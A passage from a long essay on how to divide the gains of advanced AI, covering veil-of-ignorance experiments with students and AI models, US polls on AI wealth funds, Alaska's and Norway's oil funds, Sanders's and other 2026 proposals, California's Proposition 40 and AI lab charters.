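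Groups also disagreed about how high the floor should be. The average floor was between $10,000 and $11,500 at each of the three North American universities, slightly above the $10,000 that Frohlich and Oppenheimer treated as a poverty line. In Poland it was nearly $20,000. Groups whose members favoured redistribution more set higher floors. The experiment therefore gives little guidance on how much is "enough", which a sufficientarian has to decide before writing a law.

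### What an hour in a laboratory leaves out

Most of the groups chose the kind of rule that leads to settlement B. With a floor of 80, the floor rule ranks B above D because B has the higher average. It would rank D higher only if it also included the range limit.

The experiment doesn't show that these students would have wanted to live in B. A person who doesn't know her place in B has a one-in-five chance of getting 50,000. When the payoffs are a few dollars, she risks little by taking that chance, but people choosing an income for life might be more careful. Frohlich and Oppenheimer tried to address this with the wider spreads and the $40 credit. In those versions, 21 of 30 groups still chose the floor rule and none chose the highest minimum. This suggests that small changes in the stakes don't much affect the choice, but no university could pay students enough to test the choice of a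 lifetime's income.

The students' reasons may also not apply after full automation. Many rejected a range limit because they thought people should be able to earn more by working harder. If machines do the work, a limit on fortunes won't discourage anyone from working, although it may still discourage saving. A student who cared only about incentives to work could consistently choose the floor rule in the experiment and the range limit after AGI.

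The most serious limitation is that inequality had no effects inside the laboratory. The student with the largest payment could not outbid the others for a home, pay for a political campaign or tell anyone what to do, and the group broke up at the end of the session, so nobody had to live for years with a lower rank. The experiment resembles Parfit's Divided World, where neither half of humanity can affect the other. It is therefore reasonable evidence that few people object strongly to inequality in itself, but almost no evidence about relative position or political power.

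An experiment could include a crude form of political power by having a group play ten rounds and giving the highest earner in each round extra votes on the rule for the next one. If groups then began to choose range limits, this would suggest that the original students ignored the earnings gap because it gave nobody power over them.

### Principles for an AI assistant

A later set of experiments used the veil of ignorance to study the narrower question of which principle an AI assistant should follow when it cannot help everyone equally. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five online studies with 2,508 people. Each participant played a game with three computer programs presented as other people. The four players harvested trees from fields of different density, and a bigger harvest meant a bigger bonus. An AI assistant could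 help either the players with the sparsest fields or those with the densest, where its help would produce the most trees overall. Some participants chose between these principles before learning which field was theirs, while others chose already knowing their field.

In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who knew their position, with odds between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" and found no clear difference. People may need to read a description of the principles before they think of the choice as a moral one.

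Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. After the game, they assigned each participant a new field and asked again. In the second study, among people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their principle, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. People who had chosen the largest harvest were less likely to keep to it. Only 29% of those who had chosen it behind the veil did so when they would now lose by it.

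Weidinger and colleagues offered no floor rule, so anyone who wanted to protect the worst-off could only choose Rawls's principle. That probably explains why these results appear to support Rawls, when almost no group chose his principle in the earlier experiments. The researchers recommended testing mixed principles and equal shares in future work.

Their studies also cannot separate concern for the worst-off from dislike of the gap between players, since helping the players with the sparsest fields served both aims. The researchers asked people to explain their choices and counted references to "fairness, equality, or equitability" as one category. Behind the veil in the first study, such references predicted people's choices far better than attitudes to risk did. But the veil still made participants more likely to help the worst-off in a version where they knew that the other players were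 programs. Since no other person could gain from this, some participants may have been protecting themselves in case they turned out to be the worst-off.

The game is closer to the division of AI's gains in one way, because the assistant added to people's harvests without taking anything from anyone. Someone could want AI to help the worst-off without wanting to tax the people with the best fields. The results therefore bear more on who should receive resources that nobody owns yet than on whether to limit existing fortunes.

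### Dislike of inequality and dislike of unfairness

*Why People Prefer Unequal Societies*, a 2017 review by the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom, argues that people who divide things equally in experiments may not object to inequality. In most of these experiments, nobody has a better claim than anyone else, so an equal split is also the fair one. To distinguish a preference for equality from a preference for fairness, researchers have to create cases in which fairness calls for unequal shares.

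In one study, an experimenter told children that two boys had cleaned their room and would share five erasers as a reward. Most children wanted to throw the fifth eraser away rather than give it to one of the boys. When the experimenter said that one boy had worked harder, they wanted him to have it. Throwing the eraser away is a small case of levelling down, and the children seem to have accepted it to avoid favouritism, not because they wanted equal shares in general.

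Adults also accept some inequality. Starmans and her colleagues cite a survey in which Americans described their ideal distribution of wealth, and on average gave the richest fifth more than three times as much as the poorest fifth. They conclude that economic unfairness is what troubles people. But the survey also counts against B, because this ideal is far more equal than the current US distribution.

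Adults disagree about which inequalities are fair. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues designed a game to estimate how many players held each of three fairness ideals. Players first produced money and then divided it. Each player chose how much to invest, but the experimenters set the rate of return. Suppose Ann invests 100 and her money doubles, while Ben invests 200 and his quadruples, so that together they have 1,000. A strict egalitarian gives each of them 500. A libertarian lets them keep what they produced, 200 for Ann and 800 for Ben. A liberal egalitarian holds people responsible for their choices but not for their luck, and so divides the money in proportion to what they invested, giving Ann 333 and Ben 667.

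If people mainly mind unfairness, their view of B will depend on how the fifth person got 50,000. Some owners of AI companies took large risks and worked hard. Others inherited shares or happened to join the right firm in the right year. The longer full automation lasts, the less any fortune will depend on its owner's work. A liberal egalitarian who accepts a founder's fortune today could therefore object to the same family's fortune a century later. The research on unfairness doesn't support the negative thesis, under which the origin of a gap makes no difference once everyone has enough.

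### American polls on sharing AI companies' wealth

In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked Americans about a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders. The question described a proposal for a fund "owned by the American public" and said that the law would "require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50% of their stock" to it. Half of the 1,690 respondents read that Sanders had proposed this and the other half that "a Senator" had. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) gives these results:

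| Response | "A Senator" | Senator Bernie Sanders |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% |

Without Sanders's name, 69% supported the transfer. According to the pollster's summary, *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), supporters included 82% of Democrats, 77% of independents and 59% of Republicans. With his name, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans.

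Most supporters chose "somewhat", and respondents could not answer that they were unsure. They could on another question in the same survey, about whether AI companies' own proposals for regulation were meant to protect the public, and 33% did. Many respondents had probably never thought about the stock transfer before, so their answers might change once they heard the arguments against it.

The question also left out much of what the bill would do. Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) reports that the government would gain voting shares and seats on company boards. Tilo's *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (2026) reports that the fund could pay every American more than $1,000. Verasight mentioned neither, so the 69% does not measure support for a payout. Some supporters may have assumed they would receive money. Others may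 have wanted public control of AI or disliked the companies, which 37% of respondents thought did more harm than good.

An earlier Verasight poll, reported in *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), asked 1,000 adults directly about a payout. Respondents could tick any of seven policies they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular, ticked by 39.9%, was to tax AI companies and data centers and "redistribute those tax revenues using an AI dividend payment to all Americans". Free retraining got 37.3%, easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3% and an end to tax breaks for data centers 35.9%. Only 8.7% wanted policymakers to do nothing.

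The 39.9% and 69% figures are not comparable, because someone can favour a policy without ticking its box, while a question that offers only support or opposition pushes people without a view to pick one. The dividend was also only slightly more popular than help for workers, which suggests that many people still see the problem as job loss rather than who will own the machines.

Neither question includes a limit on personal wealth. A tax could fund a dividend and still allow fortunes of any size. Transferring half the stock would halve owners' holdings but set no ceiling. A founder with $100 billion, all in AI shares, would still have $50 billion and could go on to make more. People who want everyone to have a share could therefore give the same answers as people who want to cap the largest fortunes.

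A survey could separate objections to inequality itself from objections to its effects by asking respondents to imagine that AI companies' profits already gave every household a comfortable income for life. It could then tell a random half of respondents what large fortunes can buy in politics, and ask everyone whether the law should also limit how much one person may own. If support for a limit depended on that information, this would suggest people object more to inequality's effects than to inequality itself.

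### AI models in the students' place

Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, also ran Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiment with groups of AI agents told to act as college students. The agents ranked the same four rules, received imaginary payments, discussed the rules in turn for up to ten rounds and voted in secret. The main version used three of Google's Gemini 2.5 models. The researchers then tried other companies' models and, separately, changed the language the agents worked in.

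| Groups | Floor rule | Highest minimum | Highest average | Range rule | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (34) | 23 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 models (33) | 29 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Other US models (33) | 21 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinese models (33) | 15 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents working in English (34) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Agents working in Mandarin (34) | 27 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
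| Agents working in Spanish (34) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 15 |

In the main version, 29 of 33 groups chose the floor rule, which also came first in every other version. But the Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, chose Rawls's rule almost as often as the floor rule, although only one group of students had chosen it. When the agents worked in Spanish, nearly half the groups failed to agree. Someone who asked these systems which rule is just would get an answer that depended partly on the model and language.

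Deck and colleagues note that AI groups failed to agree 9% of the time, compared with 21% for the student groups. This comparison is unfair to the students, because all seven of their failures came from the Polish groups whose discussions the experimenters had cut short.

It is also hard to know how much deliberation took place. The original experiment is famous, so the models had probably read about its results during training. The agents could not spend their payments or suffer from being poor. The 33 groups were built from three models, and copies of one model tend to reason alike, so the groups are not 33 independent samples. The Chinese and American models tested did differ, but three models from each country are too few to show that nationality is the cause.

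In other tests, a model divides things itself. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, gave four models problems that an earlier study had given to people. In each problem, several individuals value a set of goods differently, and the model has to find the fairest division. Principles can conflict in a simple case where Ann values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

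| Aim | Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal outcomes | Third good | First good | 35 | 35 |
| Highest minimum | First good | Second and third goods | 45 | 65 |
| Highest total | First and third goods | Second good | 80 | 40 |

Making outcomes equal requires throwing away the second good. This is another case of levelling down, since both people end up worse off than they would in the distribution with the highest minimum. Yet people in the earlier study often gave priority to reducing the gap between the best-off and the worst-off.

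GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rarely proposed equal outcomes, and usually did so only when the outcome had some other attraction, most often that nobody would prefer another person's share. Some problems included money that could have compensated whoever got the less valuable goods, but only GPT-4o made much use of it to reduce inequality. Yet when Hosseini and Khanna listed possible divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently picked equal ones.

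If a model picks equality from a list but doesn't produce it unaided, the reason may be that it has trouble finding the most equal division, not that it favors another principle. Finding that division means comparing many combinations, and these models were weak at such tasks. Models have since become much better at reasoning, so this failure may have disappeared. Their choices from a list may also have changed, since developers keep adjusting what they train models to value. Deck and colleagues say that findings of this kind may not hold for later models, and this applies to their own findings because developers have since replaced the models they tested.

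### Whether agreement makes a principle just

Frohlich and Oppenheimer agree that a theory of justice can't rest on a report of people's attitudes, but they argue that a rule has a claim to be just if people with different backgrounds converge on it under impartial conditions. They found that Polish and North American students differed in many attitudes, but that these differences did not predict which rule a group chose.

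This is a better argument than an appeal to a majority, but it shows less than they hope. The veil stops people from favouring their own position, but it doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that a range limit would halve output, they might reject it unanimously and impartially for a bad reason. The experiment also described every outcome as a sum of money, so a student who feared that a rich minority would dominate everyone else could not include this in the choice. Rawls placed equal basic liberties ahead of any rule for incomes, so these groups voted on only the last part of his theory.

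Deck and colleagues raise a more general objection to treating human consensus as a moral standard. How people choose does not by itself establish how they ought to choose. Someone who accepts Scanlon's objection to domination would not give it up on learning that 23 groups of students had preferred the floor rule, but would want to know whether the students had an answer to it.

Popularity matters partly because a law that most people accept is easier to keep. People often stand by a choice made behind the veil even when it costs them, which gives some reason to hope that such a law might last. Citizens may also have a right to decide how to share their country's wealth, even if they decide badly. That right is a reason to follow their vote, but it doesn't show that they are correct, and it is a weaker reason if the wealthiest people have shaped what everyone else believes. Weidinger and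 colleagues similarly write that evidence like theirs can inform a debate about values but not settle it.

A model's choice has even less authority than a vote. Developers train models on what people have written, then train them to give some kinds of answers rather than others. When a model gives the same answer as the students, it may only be repeating them. Running a million copies adds no new opinions, and a developer whose shareholders would do well under B has an interest in how its model answers questions about B. If a model produced a new argument for or against limiting fortunes, people could judge that argument on its merits.

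Models' tendencies could still affect who gets what, because people may leave practical decisions to them. Hosseini and Khanna found that the models they tested tried to maximize the total unless explicitly told to be fair. An official who forgot to mention fairness when asking such a model to allocate housing or computing power could get a very unequal result that nobody had chosen.

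## Existing dividend schemes and proposed laws to share AI wealth

A legislature that wants to share the gains of AI has to choose a rule for dividing income, as Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students did, but it also has to decide what to hand out and who will control the underlying assets. Alaska and Norway have faced these decisions for decades because both put oil revenue into public investment funds. Several American politicians now want to do something similar with AI.

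### The same income with different control

Trammell and Anson Ho, colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI, compare the main forms of payout in *Controlling the capital after AGI* (2026). They argue that the forms differ mainly in how much control they give citizens over capital, and not just over the income from it.

| Form | What each citizen gets | Citizens' control of the assets |
|---|---|---|
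| Basic services | Free care, housing, food and so on | Only by electing the people who tax and regulate companies |
| Basic income | Cash | The same as with basic services |
| Public wealth fund | Cash or services, paid for by assets the state owns | Elections, plus the votes the state casts as a shareholder |
| Individually held capital | Shares or similar assets, and the dividends on them | Citizens vote their own shares |

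Basic services and basic income give people equally little control over capital. They differ in who decides what to buy, as food stamps and cash do. A shareholder, whether a state or a person, keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, but a government that relies on taxes may lose the revenue.

Two schemes can pay everyone the same income and still divide control very differently. Suppose 1,000 people live on the profits of machines that earn 10 million a year. In the first scheme, ten people own all the machines, and the government taxes away the whole profit and pays everyone 10,000. In the second, everyone owns an equal share of the machines and receives 10,000 in dividends. The Gini coefficient for income is 0 in both schemes, but the Gini coefficient for shareholder votes is 0.99 in the first and 0 in the second. In the first scheme, the ten owners decide what the machines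 make and whether to keep them running.

Shares alone may not give people much practical control. Someone with a thousandth of the votes has little reason to study a company's plans, and a million small shareholders find it hard to act together. Trammell and Ho accept that a democratic wealth fund that used its votes aggressively could give citizens more say than scattered shares would. As an extreme illustration, they imagine giving each citizen a piece of equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or destroy it. People could then switch off capital as workers now withhold labour in a strike. They warn of immense risks, since a few reckless owners could cut off everyone's electricity.

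The government could also pay cash and let people choose whether to buy shares. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the government might not leave that choice to individuals. People might save too little, because they are used to living on wages. Large funds can invest in private companies that small savers can't reach. And a person who sells shares affects everyone else by helping someone concentrate control. A sufficientarian who cares only about income can accept the first two reasons, but the third appeals to anyone who fears domination. It also supports restricting sales, which the Russian voucher scheme failed to do.

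### Alaska's dividend

In 1976, a year before oil began to flow through the Trans-Alaska pipeline, Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and similar income into a permanent fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. The legislature decides how to use the returns, and since 1982 it has paid some of them to residents as an equal annual dividend. Anyone who has lived in Alaska for a full calendar year and intends to stay can claim the dividend, and parents claim it for their children. A formula in state law assigns roughly half of the fund's average earnings over five years to these payments.

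The fund has grown to more than $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each resident. The payments are small by comparison and vary a lot. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to create a similar national fund, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000. Prices have more than tripled since then, so the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much.

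Even small payments matter to poor families. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year, about 2% to 3% of the population. In 2018 Berman found that it substantially reduced poverty among Indigenous people in rural Alaska, though the effect had weakened over time. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of similar states and found no fall in total employment, although part-time work rose.

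The effect on inequality is much smaller because an equal payment raises the mean income without changing the difference between any two incomes. If the mean is $70,000 and the Gini coefficient is 0.42, an extra $1,000 for everyone lowers the coefficient to 0.414. Brian Kozminski and Jungho Baek reported in 2017 that higher dividends were associated with higher inequality in Alaska. This might be because richer families invest the money while poorer ones spend it. But many other things changed in the state over the same years, so the association is weak evidence that the dividend increased inequality.

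### The cut of 2016

Alaska depended on oil for most of its revenue and had no state income tax, so the fall in oil prices after 2014 left it with a deficit of several billion dollars. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, so each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula in state law required Alaska to pay the full amount. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them unanimously in 2017. Alaska's constitution forbids laws that commit revenue to a purpose in advance, and the court held that the 1976 amendment made no exception for the dividend. The legislature therefore has to approve the money every year, as it does for other programmes, and the governor can veto it. Legislators have since set the dividend by bargaining, and now use much of the fund's income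 to run the government.

The dividend's popularity did not protect it once the state ran short of money. Nearly every voter received it, and in a 1999 advisory vote more than 80% of voters had opposed spending the fund's earnings on government. The principal has remained safe because spending it would require another constitutional amendment, but the income Alaskans receive from it is not secure.

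The cut also hit poor residents much harder than rich ones. A $1,000 loss is a tenth of a $10,000 income but only a thousandth of a $1 million income. Economists at the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that a cut of this size would push 12,000 to 15,000 people into poverty. An income tax could have raised the same amount mostly from people who would hardly have noticed, but well-off residents had a reason to prefer the cut. Without other taxes to support it, an income floor can therefore become the first thing a government cuts when it needs money.

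Alaska's experience is a mild test of whether a floor would survive full automation. The state was short of money, its residents could still vote and work, and the payments continued at a lower level. But it shows that a formula in an ordinary law gives little protection. A constitutional right to the payment would have stopped the veto. Individual ownership of the fund's shares would have stopped it too, although some people would have sold their shares and later arrivals would have had none.

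### Norway's public services

Norway's government puts its net income from petroleum into a fund that invests only abroad. By the end of 2025 the fund was worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. Under a 2001 guideline, the government should over time withdraw no more than the fund's expected real return, which it now estimates at 3% a year, or nearly $11,000 per resident.

Norway puts this money into its general budget instead of sending citizens cheques. The money pays for between a fifth and a quarter of public spending, including health care, schools and pensions. Trammell and Ho therefore classify Alaska's fund as a source of dividends and Norway's as closer to universal basic services. Someone with an expensive illness gets far more from Norway's services than from an equal share in cash, while a healthy person who wants to start a business might prefer the cash.

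The guideline is an agreement between political parties, and parliament can depart from it, as it did during the pandemic. Norway's floor is therefore no more secure in law than Alaska's. It would be harder to cut in practice, because withdrawing $11,000 of services per person would mean closing hospitals and dismissing teachers, while a governor can halve a dividend by changing one figure.

The fund spreads ownership without limiting private wealth. The richest tenth of Norwegian households still own about half of all private wealth, even though Norway has an annual wealth tax. Private owners cannot control everything because the public also owns so much. Citizens control the public's share through parliament, so their control lasts only as long as parliament answers to them.

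### A three-year cash trial

OpenResearch, a nonprofit whose funders include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, ran one of the largest American trials of guaranteed income. From late 2020, a team led by the economist Eva Vivalt and the researcher Elizabeth Rhodes gave 1,000 low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years. A comparison group of 2,000 people received $50 a month. A lottery decided who got which amount. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they enrolled, and their households had earned about $30,000 a year on average.

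In results published in 2024, recipients spent more on food, rent and transport and gave more help to other people. They also worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and spent most of the freed time on leisure. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, or 13 cents less for each extra dollar they received. Stress fell and mental health improved in the first year, but both effects then faded, and the researchers found no lasting effect on physical health.

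The trial gives good evidence about a temporary payment to a few people, but a permanent national guarantee would differ. Participants knew that the money would stop, so few could safely give up a career. The trial also could not show whether payments to everybody would push up rents, because it had only a thousand recipients spread over two states. Donors paid for it, so it does not show how taxpayers would respond or whether a legislature would maintain the payments in a bad year. Alaska is a better guide on these last points, though its annual dividend is only about a twelfth of what the trial paid in a year.

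The fall in working hours would matter less after full automation, but the fading benefit to mental health may matter more if people with enough money still need something money doesn't give them. The trial could not test whether a gap between rich and poor does harm, because it barely changed how far anyone was from the richest Americans.

### What the current proposals would do

None of the four best-known American proposals includes a ceiling on personal wealth.

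| Proposal | Floor | Effect on large fortunes | Who would own more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's universal high income | High, but at no stated level | None, apart from the taxes that pay for it | Nobody |
| Sanders's AI wealth fund | Payments that vary with share prices | Halves existing stakes in large AI companies | The public, through a federal fund |
| Ideas from the Trump administration | None | Very small | The public or individual households |
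| California's Proposition 40 | More money for health care | One payment of 5% | Nobody |

### Musk's universal high income

Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI through SpaceX, has called for "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" in response to unemployment caused by AI. Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* quotes the remark as support for his own bill, but the two plans follow different principles. Musk's plan is sufficientarian because it would give everyone a high income and leave ownership of the machines as it is.

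The plan has to wait for growth because paying $100,000 a year to each of about 340 million Americans would cost $34 trillion, roughly the country's entire output. As the economy grew, a fixed payment would take a smaller share of output but fall further below the average income. Trammell and Ho assume instead that a basic income takes a given percentage of output, so recipients would share in growth and their payments would become a high income without any change in the rule.

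The main objection is that recipients would own nothing, so they would depend on a government that might no longer need them. Trammell and Ho consider this too fatalistic. They cite existing support for the elderly and the disabled, and they describe how such an arrangement could sustain itself. If one rich person evades taxes, the others in effect punish him, because their taxes pay for the courts that pursue him. They keep paying because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

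This explains how payments could continue, but doesn't show that they would have to. Trammell and Ho note that by the same logic, rich people could voluntarily support everyone else for ever if each cooperated only with others who gave, but they know of nobody who proposes relying on that. Courts and officials make a tax system more durable than charity, but only while the owners don't control them.

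### Sanders's AI wealth fund

Sanders introduced his bill in June 2026. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI data centres, computing hardware, advanced robotics, or models above a certain size. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the government held 50% of every class of its stock. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, and someone who had owned 20% of it would then own 10%. The same rule would apply to shares the company issued later, so it could not dilute the government's half. Companies with other kinds of business would first have to split off their AI operations.

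*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that paying out 5% of a $7 trillion fund each year would give each person more than $1,000. A payment of $30,000 a year would need a fund about thirty times as large.

The bill would not guarantee even the $1,000. It authorizes Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average market value on direct payments, health care, education, housing and other needs, "in such manner as Congress may provide". Congress would have to approve the money and could send all of it to hospitals or schools, so the dividend would have the same weakness as Alaska's. If share prices fell by 60%, the amount available would fall to about $400 a person. The fund might also lack cash, because fast-growing companies tend to pay small dividends or none. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to cover payments, so someone would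 have to decide to sell or find the money elsewhere.

The bill would do more to change who controls AI companies than to reduce inequality. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold half of the votes in every large AI company. It could block any decision that needs a majority, but would need another shareholder's support to pass one. It would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Private wealth would remain extremely unequal. Each American's share of the fund would be worth about $20,000, and a founder left with $50 billion would still have about 2.4 million times as much.

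The main objection is that the fund would concentrate power in the government, even though it is meant to break up private power. The president would choose the commissioners from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would also have to publish its votes. These rules would make it harder for a president to take over the commission. But a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress would control every list, and it could fill four seats with its own members and the other three with sympathetic independents.

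The American Action Forum, a centre-right policy institute, objects that government directors with the same goals would vote alike in competing companies. American antitrust law already forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors, to prevent this kind of coordination. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate how competitors behave, but the forum doubts that anybody could enforce this when every director has the same instructions. Separate trustees for each company, chosen by different bodies, would be a better safeguard and leave less power for any one party to seize.

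Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, expect the bill to put American AI companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad. The bill would continue to tax a company that moved if its managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same. That would stop a company from avoiding the tax by moving only on paper, but founders could still start new companies in other countries. In June, Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress.

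### The Trump administration and a public stake

President Trump has supported a much smaller version of the same idea. In June 2026 he told reporters that giving Americans part of the AI companies "would be a beautiful thing". According to Axios' *Trump: U.S. stake in AI giants "could be a beautiful thing"* (2026), supporters in the industry had stakes of 1% to 5% in mind. If half of the large AI companies is worth $7 trillion, a 5% stake is worth $700 billion. Paying out a twentieth of that each year would give every American about $100, compared with about $20 from a 1% stake.

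The administration had not settled how it would obtain or hold the shares, and *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported that no legal mechanism existed. According to Semafor, Altman had proposed a mixture of Alaska's fund and Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. Vice President JD Vance said that Trump preferred a share of ownership, or "pre-distribution", to handing out cash (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50% public ownership of US AI firms*). In July the talks about a stake in OpenAI were still very preliminary, according to *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026).

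Trump Accounts are an existing, modest form of individually held capital. The government puts $1,000 into the account of each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and friends and family have added more than $1 billion (Revell, 2026, *Trump Accounts explained*). By December the accounts held over $9 billion, according to the White House (2026, *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion*). SpaceX and Musk have also promised shares, and SpaceX will issue new stock for its part, so its other shareholders will bear some of the cost (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*).

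Even if every child has an account, their holdings can be unequal, because families can add up to $5,000 a year. At a return of 7%, the government's $1,000 alone would grow to about $3,400 in 18 years. If a child's parents also added the maximum each year, the account would reach about $173,000, more than fifty times as much. The accounts would also give children little control of companies, because the money goes into funds that track the stock market, and the managers of such funds usually vote the shares. If the government put AI stock into the accounts, it could narrow the gap by giving more to children from poor families.

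The usual objection to government stakes in AI companies is the conflict of interest. Axios points out that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest when deciding whether to restrict one of the company's models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as an owner to insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty making a profit. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that critics of such stakes overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

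Putting the shares in household accounts would remove the government's direct financial interest, though a president who had promised families growing savings might still hesitate to approve a rule that lowered the shares' value. A 5% stake gives the public little money and few votes, but may still give officials a reason to protect the share price. The benefits Wilkins and Tucker have in mind seem more likely if the public holds enough shares to change what a company does.

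Futurism objects to OpenAI's version, which the company calls a "Public Wealth Fund", because it would make people's welfare depend on the booms and busts of the technology industry. OpenAI would presumably reply that the fund could hold many kinds of assets, including shares in companies that use AI. That would make the returns steadier, but shares of any kind can lose half their value in a bad year, so it is safer to use a fund to supplement a floor than to replace one.

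### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, *The 2026 Billionaire Tax Act*, which proposed a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of people who lived in the state and owned more than $1 billion at the start of the year. It exempted real estate and certain retirement savings. A health workers' union sponsored the measure after federal cuts to health care funding, and 90% of the revenue would have gone to health programmes.

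California voters rejected Prop 40, a 5% tax on billionaires. When the Associated Press called the result, 83% of votes had been counted and 53.8% were against (Inquisitr, *California voters reject Prop 40's 5% billionaire tax, AP projects*, 2026). Silicon Valley billionaires largely financed the campaign against it, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one (CalMatters, *California voters reject Prop 40 billionaire tax*, 2026). This fits the worry that the very rich can use politics to protect their wealth. But the spending may not have decided the vote, because Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the tax and Democrats were divided over it (Kaplow, 2026).

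Proposition 40 was closer to a sufficiency measure than to a limit on wealth. It would have paid for a basic service and left everyone it taxed very rich. Someone with $10 billion in taxable assets would have paid $500 million. At a 10% annual return, the remaining $9.5 billion would have grown back to $10 billion in less than seven months. The tax would not have transferred shares to the public, except perhaps where owners sold some to pay it.

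Opponents mainly argued that billionaires would leave. The Hoover Institution's *PROP 40* estimates that the state would have lost a net $25 billion, because people who moved away would no longer pay California income tax. The measure tried to prevent this by taxing anyone who had been a resident on January 1, 2026, even if they left later. The California Budget Center expected opponents to challenge that date in court and considered the outcome uncertain.

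If the courts had upheld the date, it would have stopped people from escaping this tax, but a billionaire who expected another would still have had a reason to move before the next cut-off date. A single tax does the least damage when people believe it won't be repeated, and the union's plan to try again in 2028 makes that harder to believe. A national tax would be more difficult to avoid, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live and charges many of those who renounce their citizenship an exit tax.

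## What lab charters and AI value specifications say, and what they should say

AI companies can commit to sharing their gains without a law requiring it. Some have done so in charters, in which a company states what it owes the public. Developers also publish value specifications, which describe the values and conduct they train their AI models towards. A principle that belongs in a charter may not belong in a value specification, because a charter governs what a company does with its own money and power, while a value specification affects what a model does for everyone who uses it.

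### The promises in force

OpenAI's early mission statement came close to promising equality. Fortune (2026) reviewed the organization's filings and found that its mission statement for 2016 and 2017 included making AI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018 and still on its website in June 2026, does not include the word "evenly". It commits the company to using any influence over AGI "for the benefit of all" and to avoiding uses that "unduly concentrate power".

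The difference matters for the choice between B and D. If all five people had 100 before AGI, B meets the standard of "the benefit of all", since even the poorest ends up with 120, but it would fail a requirement of even distribution. The words about power might also rule out B, but OpenAI doesn't define how much concentration is undue.

Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes something more like a floor, "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". He also promises to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", and wants key decisions about AI made through democratic processes and "with egalitarian principles". Here "egalitarian" describes how people should make decisions, not how they should divide money. He leaves distribution to governments, which he thinks may need new economic models. In June, OpenAI (2026) named public wealth funds, tax modernization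 and adaptive safety nets as ideas for governments to develop, without saying how large any of them should be.

OpenAI's own contribution is mostly free access to ChatGPT. It reports that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, which is also true of the global workforce. Free access is worth a lot to someone who can use it to earn a living, but it gives nobody a claim on the profits, which matter more once a person's work has no market value.

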